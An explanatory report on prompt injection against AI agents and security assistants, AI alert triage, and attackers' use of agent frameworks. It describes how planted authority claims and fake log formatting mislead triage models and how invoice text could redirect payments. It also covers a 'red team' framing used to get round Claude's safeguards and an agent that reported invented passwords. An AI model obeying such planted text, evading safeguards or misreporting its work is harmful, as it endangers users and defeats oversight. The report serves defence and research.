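Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) reports a demonstration in which planted instructions extracted users' full chat histories from the chatbot Grok without the users clicking anything. The instructions arrived encrypted and Grok decrypted them in its own isolated workspace, so a filter that checked the incoming text for suspicious wording would have found none. Adversa AI sells protection for AI agents, and its demonstration is not evidence that criminals have used the method.

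Criminals are developing indirect injection tools to use against AI agents, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams each broke AI agents in a different way within ten days in July. Their targets included Claude's browser extension and the memory that agents keep.

### Security assistants that read the attacker's words

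Intruders can deliver misleading text to a security assistant even more easily, because they write much of what appears in the logs it reads. Security operations centres increasingly use language models to sort alerts and summarise these logs. A web server records the address a visitor requests and the browser the visitor claims to use, and a login page records the user names people try. An attacker can add a sentence for the model to the same request that carries the attack, and the server will log both.

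Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this on GPT-4o mini, a small, older OpenAI model. They generated artificial logs, with 120 malicious entries in each test, and asked the model to classify entries, summarise incidents or recommend a response. They planted four kinds of text:

- blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions
- false claims to speak for the security team
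- imitations of the system's own formatting, such as a fake end to the log followed by a verdict
- orders made to look like encoded data

The blunt orders never got the model to classify a malicious entry as harmless, and the supposedly encoded ones almost never worked in any task. False authority worked on 68% of entries when the model had no protection, and fake formatting spoiled 96% of unprotected summaries.

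Pandey and Bhujang report that their strongest defence cut the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. That average includes kinds of text that hardly ever work, which a sensible attacker would not use. The table shows the success rate of the most successful kind for each task.

| Protection | Classifying | Summarising | Recommending a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
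| Tags that mark log fields as untrusted | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Tags and a keyword filter | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Tags and a fixed choice of answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

The defence with the lowest average is no better than the keyword filter against this attacker. A model limited to fixed answers cannot write a misleading paragraph, but it can still choose the wrong answer.

The damage to summaries was also hard to spot. The model usually left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, and rarely called it harmless outright. An analyst who relies on such a summary may close the incident without seeing the evidence, even if the attacker hasn't flooded the team with alerts.

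These rates are weak evidence about commercial products running newer models on real logs, and they may also date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier research. It predicted that blunt orders would succeed 92% of the time against an unprotected classifier, but the actual rate was zero. But their model could only give advice, and an attacker could gain more from one that could also close tickets or change firewall rules.

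### Agents that pay, approve or change records

Banks and government offices handle documents written by people who want something from them. If a company's agent reads invoices and prepares payments, a fraudster could send an invoice with hidden text saying that the supplier has changed banks. If the agent can update the supplier's record, every later payment to that supplier goes to the fraudster, including payments for genuine invoices. An agent that assesses benefit claims has the same weakness, because the applicant supplies the documents used to decide the claim. Neither attack requires data to leave the organisation, so a control that only watches for leaks would miss both.

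Attackers have tried something similar on AI agents that can spend cryptocurrency. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making payments. The finding does not show that any agent paid or that the attackers used AI themselves.

### Success rates against current models

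Models have become much harder to hijack during 2026. In February, with no safeguards in place, an attacker targeting Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts, VentureBeat reported. By September, in a comparable though not identical test, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2 of 14 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each.

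The broadest comparison is a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI developers. It replays 1,804 attacks from public competitions in 37 scenarios, including data theft and unintended financial transactions. According to Anthropic, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the success rate was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most others.

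Even a 0.1% success rate matters when an attack takes almost no effort to repeat. At that rate, an email sent to a thousand inboxes would hijack about one agent. A skilled attacker would also keep improving one attack until it worked, rather than pick attacks at random from an old collection, so Anthropic also tests with attackers that adapt. Gray Swan's automated attacker for coding and computer use trains on the same scenarios in which it is later tested, and gets 200 attempts at each. For browsers, red teamers (people hired to attack a system to test it) developed attacks against an older Claude model. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

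| Test | Fable 5.1, no injection safeguards | Fable 5.1, with safeguards | Opus 5, no injection safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Browser | 2.64% | 0% | 2.09% | 0% |

The first two rows show the same models facing different attackers. Gray Swan trained the stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and Opus 5's failure rate without safeguards rose from under 3% to over 90%. Even with safeguards, the stronger attacker beat Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic rightly calls this test very permissive, since a real attacker doesn't know the exact task in advance and risks detection with every failure. But the comparison shows that a low failure rate may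 only reflect a weak attacker.

Another safeguard caused most of Fable 5.1's failures. When a classifier suspects that a request involves hacking, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, about 64% of requests went to the older model, including every one that led to a successful attack. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 itself. The classifier may have diverted the most dangerous requests, so this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted them.

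Anthropic's newer *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) finds that the model has become worse at resisting instructions in text that users paste in themselves, such as a suspicious email that an employee copies into the chat to ask about.

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a score of 97.13% for resisting indirect injection attacks, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. That implies about one attack in 35 succeeded, but the tests differ too much for a comparison with Claude. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find harder cases. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office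 tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has an interest in such results.

### Why published defences failed

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) had already shown in *The Attacker Moves Second* that testing defences against a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, ten aimed mainly at prompt injection and two at jailbreaks. Most had originally been reported to let almost no attacks through. The team adapted its attacks to each defence and beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

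In its automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes a piece of text, tries it on the protected model, scores the result and uses the score to write better versions. The team also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

Some of the defences only change the prompt, for example by marking which text to trust or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Standard attacks succeeded against these as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. It found text that presented the malicious action as a necessary step in the user's own task, so repeating the request did not help. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with standard attacks to 96% with the adaptive search.

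Separate detectors that screen the input did little better. Three of the four let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Much of the successful attack text looked like routine office policy, and a detector strict enough to flag it would also flag many honest messages. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

On a subset of the tests that both attempted, the human participants collectively broke every case, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The study deliberately gave attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, detailed feedback from the defence, so it does not measure how often a criminal would succeed against a real product. But its results undermine any claim of safety based on a list of known attacks.

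### Limiting what a hijacked model can do

Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes follow planted text, and to design the system so that this does little damage. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in Bob's latest email. One model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the address, find the report and send it. A second model reads the email and extracts the address, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.

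An instruction in Bob's email to forward other files has no effect, because the model that wrote the program never received it. The instruction could still cause the second model to extract the wrong address. So the software checks a rule before sending, such as one on whether this report may go to an address taken from an email. The rule is ordinary code, so persuasive wording cannot change it.

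CaMeL's protection makes the agent less useful. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Somebody also has to write the rules. The design suits tasks whose steps are clear from the start, but not a request such as "do whatever this email asks". It protects the agent's actions but doesn't ensure that what the model reports is accurate, so a model that summarises logs could still describe an attack as routine traffic.

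Microsoft has developed a related system, FIDES, which controls where information may flow inside an agent and is meant to block indirect injection with fixed rules, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

A simpler defence is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that summarises email does not need to send it, and one that prepares payments does not need to edit suppliers' bank details. After EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside emails in certain contexts. Excluding those emails keeps out any instructions hidden in them, but Copilot then also misses relevant information from customers and suppliers.

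Organisations can also require a person to approve risky actions. This would not have stopped EchoLeak, where the data left through an image that the chat window loaded automatically. Approval works better for payments, but it causes delays, and people who approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them. Anthropic's coding agent now uses a classifier by default to block potentially dangerous actions. This demands less of the user's attention but again relies on a trained model that an attacker can try to fool. For a change of bank details, the person approving it also needs evidence from outside the agent, such as a call to the supplier on a number already on file, because the agent's explanation may come from the fraudster's invoice.

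## How automated security alerts are silenced or drowned out

Planting instructions in a log is only one way to keep an alert from reaching a person. Suppose an intruder logs in to a company's accounts server at 2 a.m. with a stolen password and starts copying files. A sensor, usually a small program on the server, has to notice this and record it in a log. A detector has to score the record and raise an alert. A person or program then has to triage the alert, deciding quickly whether to close it or pass it on for investigation. Finally, an analyst has to read the alert and act on it.

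The intruder needs only one of these steps to fail. The sensor may be off, or the company may never have installed one on that server. The log may be missing. The detector may treat the login as legitimate because the password was correct. The alert may be closed during triage on the assumption that an accountant was working late, or it may sit unread in a queue until morning. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), a review of 661 cases Sophos handled in the year to October 2025, found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours.

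Failures along this chain are common. Mandiant, a Google-owned company, reports in *M-Trends 2026* (2026) that only 52% of the organisations whose intrusions it investigated in 2025 had found the evidence themselves. Another 34% heard from outsiders such as the police or a security company, and 14% heard from the attackers, usually in a ransom note. The failure rate across all intrusions may be lower, because a company that stops an intruder in the first hour has little reason to hire Mandiant.

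### Disabled sensors and missing logs

The main sensor on most office computers is endpoint protection, software that watches running programs, blocks some of them and reports to the security team. An intruder who gains administrator rights can often turn this software off or change its settings.

Mandiant found that intruders impaired defences in 16.5% of its 2025 investigations. They disabled or altered security tools in 10.2%, tampered with a firewall in 9.0% and turned off Windows event logging in 4.4%, sometimes doing several of these in one attack. They erased existing Windows event logs in 4.6%. The real figures are probably higher, since successful tampering also destroys the evidence that it happened. Little of this can be attributed to AI. Mandiant recorded attackers obtaining AI tools in only 0.2% of investigations, although victims' systems rarely show whether an attacker used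 a model.

Ransomware groups increasingly use tools that shut down endpoint protection, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Groups Increasingly Deploy EDR Kill Techniques*, which reports findings from Halcyon, a seller of ransomware protection. One group, The Gentlemen, takes apart its rivals' malware and copies the best evasion methods into its own. Sophos reports that leaked chats confirm the group has used AI to write scripts, but that does not show that AI did the copying.

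Other intruders avoid the sensor. A Chinese-linked espionage group that Mandiant tracks hid its malware on network appliances that cannot run endpoint protection, a method that does not require AI. Sophos found unprotected systems in 29% of its cases.

Missing logs were also among its most frequent findings, more often because of neglect than sabotage. Cases in which the victim had not kept logs long enough doubled in a year, largely because some firewalls delete them after seven days by default, and a few after 24 hours. Without firewall logs, investigators often could not tell whether a ransomware group had also stolen data.

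### STAC6994

Sophos found that an operator it calls STAC6994 was using a dozen AI agents to write malware and test it against endpoint protection. The attacker had to run Sophos's product to test against it, and the product detected the activity. Sophos's *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* reports that an unfamiliar machine appeared under a customer's account and raised alerts about malicious files in a folder called "test".

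One agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, set rules for the others. The agents' instructions were to read published security research, pick out attack techniques, work out which tools each one required, test it in the lab and report the result. Other agents wrote documentation or set up virtual machines. The agents first reported a high failure rate and later near-total success, which Sophos doubted. The attacker had described the project as a "red team" framework, which Sophos thinks was probably a way around Claude's safeguards.

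People still reviewed the results and directed the work. The part of the toolkit that looked most autonomous, a program that mapped a victim's network, chose each step from a fixed list and did not use a language model to reason. Sophos also found no AI inside the finished malware. The evidence therefore shows that AI was used to develop and test the malware, but does not show that it was used to run the attacks.

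Sophos at first only linked this work to known ransomware and data theft operations, but later confirmed that the same operator had since carried out ransomware and data theft attacks. According to the introduction of the later report, the operator used the agents' output in them. Sophos's accounts do not name the victims or the ransomware, or show which modules, if any, got past endpoint protection in those attacks. The link between the operator and ransomware therefore rests on Sophos's word, and it is unknown how much the AI-assisted evasion contributed.

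### Too many alerts to read

Even if every sensor works, a team may receive more alerts than it can read. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), used Bayes' theorem to explain why:

> share of alerts that are real = (share of events that are malicious × detection rate) ÷ (share of events that raise an alert)

If a company logs 1,000,000 events a day and 10 of them are malicious, a detector that catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones will produce about 10 real alerts and 1,000 false ones. Only about 1% of the alerts are real. If analysts can read 200 alerts a day and can't tell in advance which ones matter, they will read about a fifth of them, including on average two of the ten real ones.

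A better detection rate would hardly help, because the detector already catches nearly everything. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 110 alerts, few enough for the analysts to read them all. Axelsson's main point was that the false alarm rate limits how useful a detector can be. In the paper's example, two intrusions a day leave 20 traces among a million records. Even if a detector catches every trace, it must wrongly flag no more than one in 100,000 harmless records for at least two-thirds of its alerts to be real.

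People also stop believing an alarm that is usually wrong. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but research on power stations and factories suggested that most operators no longer trust an alarm once half its warnings are false, well below the 99% in the invented company.

An attacker can make this worse by deliberately setting off false alarms. If the attacker adds 4,000 decoy alerts a day, analysts who still read 200 will see only 4% of the total. Their chance of reading at least one of that day's ten real alerts falls from about 90% to about a third.

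Flooding analysts with decoy alerts has drawbacks for the attacker. Security software merges alerts that look alike, so the decoys have to vary. They also have to seem as serious as the real attack, or the analysts will read the real alert first. In one two-week period, Sophos reduced 11.8 trillion events to 81,573 serious alerts, fewer than 50 per customer, partly by removing duplicates and ranking what remained. A jump from 1,000 alerts to 5,000 also warns analysts that something is wrong. Mandiant's breakdown of how intruders hide has no entry for deliberate flooding, so it is unclear how often attackers try it.

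### What AI triage does and how well it works

AI triage is meant to investigate every alert, however many arrive. An AI agent receives the alert, searches the logs for related activity (such as where the user normally logs in from), and closes the alert or escalates it to an analyst with written reasons. In *CORTEX* (2025), several cooperating agents took about two and a half minutes per alert and wrongly escalated 14.2% of the harmless ones, compared with 24.9% for the best single agent.

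Most figures on how much time AI tools save security analysts come from vendors. Bono (2025), of Microsoft, ran a randomised trial of the company's own agent for sorting suspicious emails reported by users. Analysts who had the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. They did not simply accept the agent's verdict when it called an email malicious, but accepting a verdict of "harmless" without checking is the more dangerous mistake. In Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue*, a study of 148 analysts run with the vendor Dropzone AI, those using Dropzone's tool finished two test investigations 45% and 61% faster. They also reached the right conclusion more often, 97% against 68% in one test and 85% against 63% in the other.

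Accuracy figures are easier to find outside vendors' trials, but they vary widely. The agent tested in *SIR-Bench* (2026) missed 14 of 475 real attacks and failed to dismiss about 27% of the false alarms. Human analysts typically catch 85–90% of attacks, according to the paper, but that range comes from general operational data, not from analysts working through the same alerts.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity, including a staged attack, and gave 1,247 alerts to five common agent designs, all running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The best design closed 40.4% of the alerts that belonged to the attack, and the worst closed 70.2%. The researchers then built their own system, AIDA, which missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. In AIDA, one agent proposes a verdict,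 a second challenges it and a third judges between them.

The table applies these error rates to the invented company's 1,010 alerts, without the decoys.

| Triage | Alerts passed to analysts | Real alerts that analysts read |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,010 | 2 of 10 |
| Best of the five common designs | 7 | 6 of 10 |
| SIR-Bench agent | 276 | 7 of 10 |
| AIDA | 21 | nearly all |

An agent that wrongly closes the alerts for four in ten attacks still triples the number of attacks this overloaded team sees. The SIR-Bench agent catches almost every attack but does only slightly better, because it passes on more alerts than the team can read.

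But these rates may not hold elsewhere, and AIDA's in particular looks flattering. In the sample that Tsegai and colleagues used, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules about web server errors, and neither rule produced any harmless alerts. Escalating only the alerts from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, which beats AIDA. Nobody would have known to do that in advance, but it suggests the sample was easier than real triage, which is hard because attacks and ordinary work often trigger the same rule. The researchers also designed AIDA around failures they had seen on these same alerts.

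GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may do better. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised every real attack and 46 of 50 false alarms. But in that test the model received a recording of the relevant network traffic, while Tsegai and colleagues' agents had to decide what to look for. A small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, did almost as well as GPT-4.1 when it ran inside AIDA. How the investigation is organised therefore seems to matter at least as much as the model.

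### The risk of closing alerts automatically

Most of the five agent designs gathered less evidence before closing an alert than before escalating it. One would expect the opposite, because probably nobody will look at an alert again once an agent closes it. An unread alert stays in the queue, where a later clue may lead someone back to it.

The agents were especially bad at interpreting searches that found nothing. One common design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one returned something. An empty result may mean that nothing happened, or that the agent searched for the wrong name or the wrong hour. Across all five designs, 18% of the alerts closed after entirely empty searches were attacks. This was the same share as in the whole sample, so the agents did no better than if they had picked those alerts at random.

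An intruder could delete or disable the logs that an agent would search, and the missing evidence would then help to close the alert. Tsegai and colleagues did not test deliberate deletion, but their results suggest that it would work against designs that count missing evidence as a sign of safety. AIDA's judge closes an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or if the search was thorough enough to justify closing it.

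Asking the agent to check its own work introduced more errors than it fixed. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

A triage agent's mistakes can also affect the detector, because some systems learn from closed alerts which kinds of event to stop flagging. If the agent repeatedly closes one kind of attack as harmless, the detector may learn to ignore it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) warns that attackers could create such blind spots deliberately, a form of poisoning in which the triage agent supplies the bad labels.

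Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres at 17 organisations. Most valued language models for routine work such as reports but rejected them for detecting attacks or analysing incidents. Interviewees usually complain about false alarms from security tools, but with language models they worried more that a team would trust the model too much and miss attacks. They also felt that competition left them little choice about adopting language models. Some of the interviews date from early 2025, when models were much weaker.

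*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion at one working security centre that investigates each case and drafts a report, but only a person can close the case. This protects against a careless AI agent only if that person reads more than the draft.

### Checks that do not rely on an alert

A security team can treat a sensor's silence as an alert. Each sensor sends a short message every few minutes, and a separate system detects when the messages stop. Laptops also stop sending them when somebody closes the lid, so this check produces false alarms unless the team looks for other evidence that the machine is running, such as network traffic. An intruder might also leave the sensor running but stop it from reporting certain events. To catch that, staff can trigger a harmless test event on the machine and check whether an alert reaches an analyst.

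Logs are safer if each machine immediately sends a copy to a separate store that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit or delete old ones. The store needs its own administrators and passwords, or an intruder who takes over the company's main administrator account can take over the store too. It also has to keep the copies long enough for them to still exist when someone discovers the intrusion. Half of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undiscovered for 14 days or more. By then, a firewall that keeps seven days of logs would have deleted the record of the break-in.

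Reconciliation compares records from two independent systems, so an intruder would have to falsify both in the same way to avoid a mismatch. A bank can check the payments it sent against its customers' instructions, and a company can check the connections its firewall recorded against those in a server's log. This can reveal an attack that never raised an alert, but often only after the money or data is gone.

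Analysts can recheck a random sample of closed alerts to find out how often triage is wrong. In the invented company, the best of the five common designs would close about 1,000 alerts a day, four of them real attacks. An analyst who rechecks 50 a day has roughly an 18% chance of finding a missed attack on any one day and about a 76% chance within a week. This is too slow to stop most individual attacks, but it would soon show that the agent is unreliable. The analyst would find more missed attacks by concentrating on alerts closed after empty searches, where attacks were about twice as common as among other closed alerts in Tsegai and colleagues' study. Part of the sample should still be random, so that an attacker can't predict which closed alerts analysts will recheck.

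## How AI agents carry out an intrusion

In October 2026, an operator with access to a global pharmaceutical company's network used one sentence of Chinese to tell AI agents to find Windows machines without CrowdStrike's sensor. The agents' work was less likely to raise an alert on those machines. CrowdStrike recovered the instruction, and *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reproduces it.

The agents belonged to ARTEX, an agentic attack framework, which is software that lets AI agents plan and carry out an intrusion. Developers often publish such frameworks for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses), but the software works the same way without authorisation.

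### Planners, workers and a shared record

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so each input has to contain all the information required for the next step. An agent that works alone on a large network soon fills that input with scan results and failed logins, and may lose track of its plan. In ARTEX, a main agent hands tasks to planner agents, which choose the next steps, and worker agents, which carry them out. All of them share a graph of their findings, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*. The graph links facts, for example that a server belongs to a certain company and that a certain password failed there.

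An intrusion goes round the same loop many times:

1. The operator names a target and an objective in ordinary language.
2. A planner reads the graph and picks a step, such as finding the company's login pages.
3. A worker runs an ordinary hacking tool to carry out that step and reads the output.
4. The software adds the findings to the graph, and the planner chooses again. If a route fails, it tries a variation or another route.
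5. The operator watches and can type a new instruction at any time.

Several workers can run at once, and each can use what the others find. If one finds a password in a mailbox, the planner can have another worker try it on the company's remote access system.

This rereading takes a lot of computing. Zorz reports that the planners in one intrusion read about 1.4 billion tokens (word fragments). If a planner read 100,000 tokens of notes before each decision, that would be 14,000 decisions.

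The model can run outside the victim's network. Zorz also describes a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, which the security company Kaspersky investigated. The attackers, who probably spoke Chinese, used a different open-source framework, CyberStrikeAI. The language model ran on their own server and sent commands to a small program on the victim's machine. That program contained no AI, so a search of the victim's computers for AI software would have found nothing.

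These attackers broke in by hand, looked around for about a day and then paused for two weeks. Once they installed the agent, it secured lasting access and examined the local machine within two minutes, then spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, moving to other machines, collecting passwords and exporting a database took less than an hour. The attackers controlled the main administrator accounts three to four days after installing the agent. The steps Kaspersky timed took about six hours in total, so the length of the intrusion may have depended as much on the attackers' pace as on the agent's.

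### The spread of ARTEX

A Chinese developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, and in September it won a contest for attack tools run by the technology company Baidu. Criminals and spies were already using it. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) dates malicious use to August at the latest. On 8 October, after attacks on South Korean banks had made the tool notorious, the developer withdrew the code, writing that ARTEX was meant for research and authorised testing. Other users had already made more than 12,000 copies, according to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026), which reports findings by the security company Wiz. A commercial version, ARTEX PRO, is also available.

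ARTEX kept spreading after its code was withdrawn. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control consoles visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the withdrawal. The publicity probably led many people to install it. Some of those people are researchers and authorised testers, so the count is not the number of attackers. The count is also a total for almost six months, whereas the FBI's figure for early November was a little over 1,600. Neither figure includes consoles behind a firewall.

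ARTEX has no built-in model, so the operator has to connect it to one. The FBI lists Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among those it works with. An attacker banned by one AI company can therefore switch to another company's model. DeepSeek's Flash models are by far the most common on the attackers' installations that investigators have examined. The FBI attributes this to the models' ability, low price and lack of visible resistance to requests presented as penetration testing.

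The name of a tool can also mislead people about the model behind it. In the South Korean bank attacks, CrowdStrike found session histories from Anthropic's Claude Code, but the attacker had run at least some of those sessions on other companies' models, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026).

State-backed groups began using the framework within months. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), published on 25 November, names six groups that have used it: Storm-0940, Storm-3358, Crystal Typhoon, Salt Typhoon, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet. The two Sleet groups have links to North Korea and the other four to China, according to Faisal (2026) in *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI*.

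This change was rapid. In March, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) described attackers' use of agents as early experimentation, "not yet observed at scale". In April, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) added that a human was typically still involved.

The groups on Microsoft's list have used ARTEX, though perhaps for only a small part of their work. Microsoft says the groups are speeding up their existing reconnaissance, password attacks and break-ins through web applications. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) found that North Korean groups differ in how far they have adopted AI.

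### One operator and 200 targets

The instruction about sensors came from Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group active since 2021. The group started using ARTEX on 17 October and within 11 days had aimed it at more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, all from a single controller. CrowdStrike obtained the controller's files, including the agents' transcripts, because they were sometimes left exposed. The transcripts establish that the group used AI, and they are better evidence than is usually available.

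The number of victims is much less certain. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's estimate that about 70% of the targets, or some 140, were either confirmed victims or showed signs that gave it moderate confidence of a break-in. Kapko's headline describes all 140 as compromised. CrowdStrike confirmed further activity after the break-in at nine organisations, where the group installed malware for lasting remote access. The number of successful intrusions could lie anywhere between nine and about 140.

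The transcripts also show the operator stepping in at decision points, for example to have the agents extract administrators' passwords, and supplying material from earlier thefts. For the attack on a Greek government body, the operator provided a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory, which contained keys that probably nobody had changed since. The agents used the keys to forge an administrator's pass and read mailboxes. They carried out these steps quickly, but without the old keys they would have needed another way in.

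CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Kapko that an intruder at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, and that ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The difference in productivity is smaller than those figures suggest, because agents retry many small variations of a failed step, whereas a skilled person may see after two failures that the approach won't work. Kapko also reports requests as often as every ten seconds, or 360 an hour, so the 1,500 figure probably comes from several tasks running in parallel.

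### ConnectWise and the Japanese companies

ConnectWise makes software that IT companies use to manage their customers' computers. Its Cloud Backup service copies data from Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, so customers have to give it extensive access to their accounts. In October, attackers used stolen Cloud Backup credentials to reach customers' accounts, and ConnectWise shut down several services. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that Microsoft attributed the campaign to Storm-0940 because internet addresses that ConnectWise published matched those in Microsoft's own investigations.

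Microsoft states as fact that the group used ARTEX, although those addresses identify only the group. According to IntelFusions, Wiz also saw ARTEX activity overlapping with Storm-0940's at other software vendors. Within minutes of first contact, the agent downloaded the code and technical documentation that a vendor's web application exposed. It then looked for customer data and ways to bypass the login. Software vendors are attractive targets because breaking into one can give attackers a route to everyone who uses its product.

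Accounts differ on whether the ConnectWise attackers gained access to customer environments or only tried to sign in, so only the attempts are safe to assume. According to the FBI's alert of 13 November, the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer environments. In the copy of the alert in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the compromise "resulted in attempted sign-ins" to the same number.

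Microsoft reported that the campaign made 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, with more than 111,000 failed attempts on 11 October alone. At that pace, 111,000 attempts take about 38 minutes, and nearly 98% of all the activity received a reply that the account was locked. The sign-in rate matters little, because a simple script can guess passwords at a locked account just as fast. The time the group took to complete whole intrusions is better evidence of what the agents added. Since September, the group had several times gone from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in under three hours, although most of its attempts failed.

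The evidence from Japan is weaker. Investigators found ARTEX on infrastructure used to target Japanese companies, and eight companies disclosed breaches, according to eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026). The attackers evidently had the tool, but this doesn't show that its agents carried out any particular breach, because a server can hold many tools and an attacker may use only some of them against each victim.

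### The espionage campaign of November 2025

Eight months before ARTEX appeared, a campaign against about 30 organisations worked in much the same way. Anthropic disclosed it in November 2025. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a later Anthropic study (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), reports that the attackers connected Claude Code to open-source penetration testing tools. Claude executed commands and made decisions itself, from reconnaissance through to copying data out.

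Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, but people made the decisions at a few points, such as whether to move from reconnaissance to an attack and which data to take. The model also overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work. People therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic saw as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

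If an operator's time limits the number of attacks, raising the agents' share of the work from 80% to 90% doubles the number of intrusions the operator can manage. Suppose an intrusion takes 40 hours without agents, so an operator can manage one a week. If agents do 80% of the work, each intrusion takes the operator eight hours, and the operator can manage five a week. At 90%, each takes four hours, and the operator can manage ten. But Anthropic's estimate was not a measurement of hours, and checking passwords the agents invented adds new work.

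Critics doubted the novelty of the campaign and the evidence for it. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, pointed out that the attackers had not invented anything new. Dan Tentler, who runs a security testing company, did not believe that attackers could get so much out of a model that often gave other users poor results. Anthropic had not published any server addresses or malware samples that outsiders could use to check its account.

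Guru and colleagues in effect concede the point about techniques. The attackers used 30 of the techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, and dozens of users whom Anthropic rated as medium risk used about as many. Anthropic thinks the attackers stood out because they had an agent link the techniques into a whole operation. Anthropic is again describing its own case, so this does not answer the complaint about evidence. But ARTEX makes Tentler's objection harder to defend. Although CrowdStrike's transcripts cannot confirm the 80–90% figure, they show a different group getting similar work out of other companies' models, with a person again stepping in only at certain points.

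### What 832 banned accounts show

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose these from a larger number of banned accounts because Anthropic had recorded their activity in enough detail, so the sample was not random. The researchers summarized what each user had done, identified the methods and matched them to ATT&CK, which then had 14 goals. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

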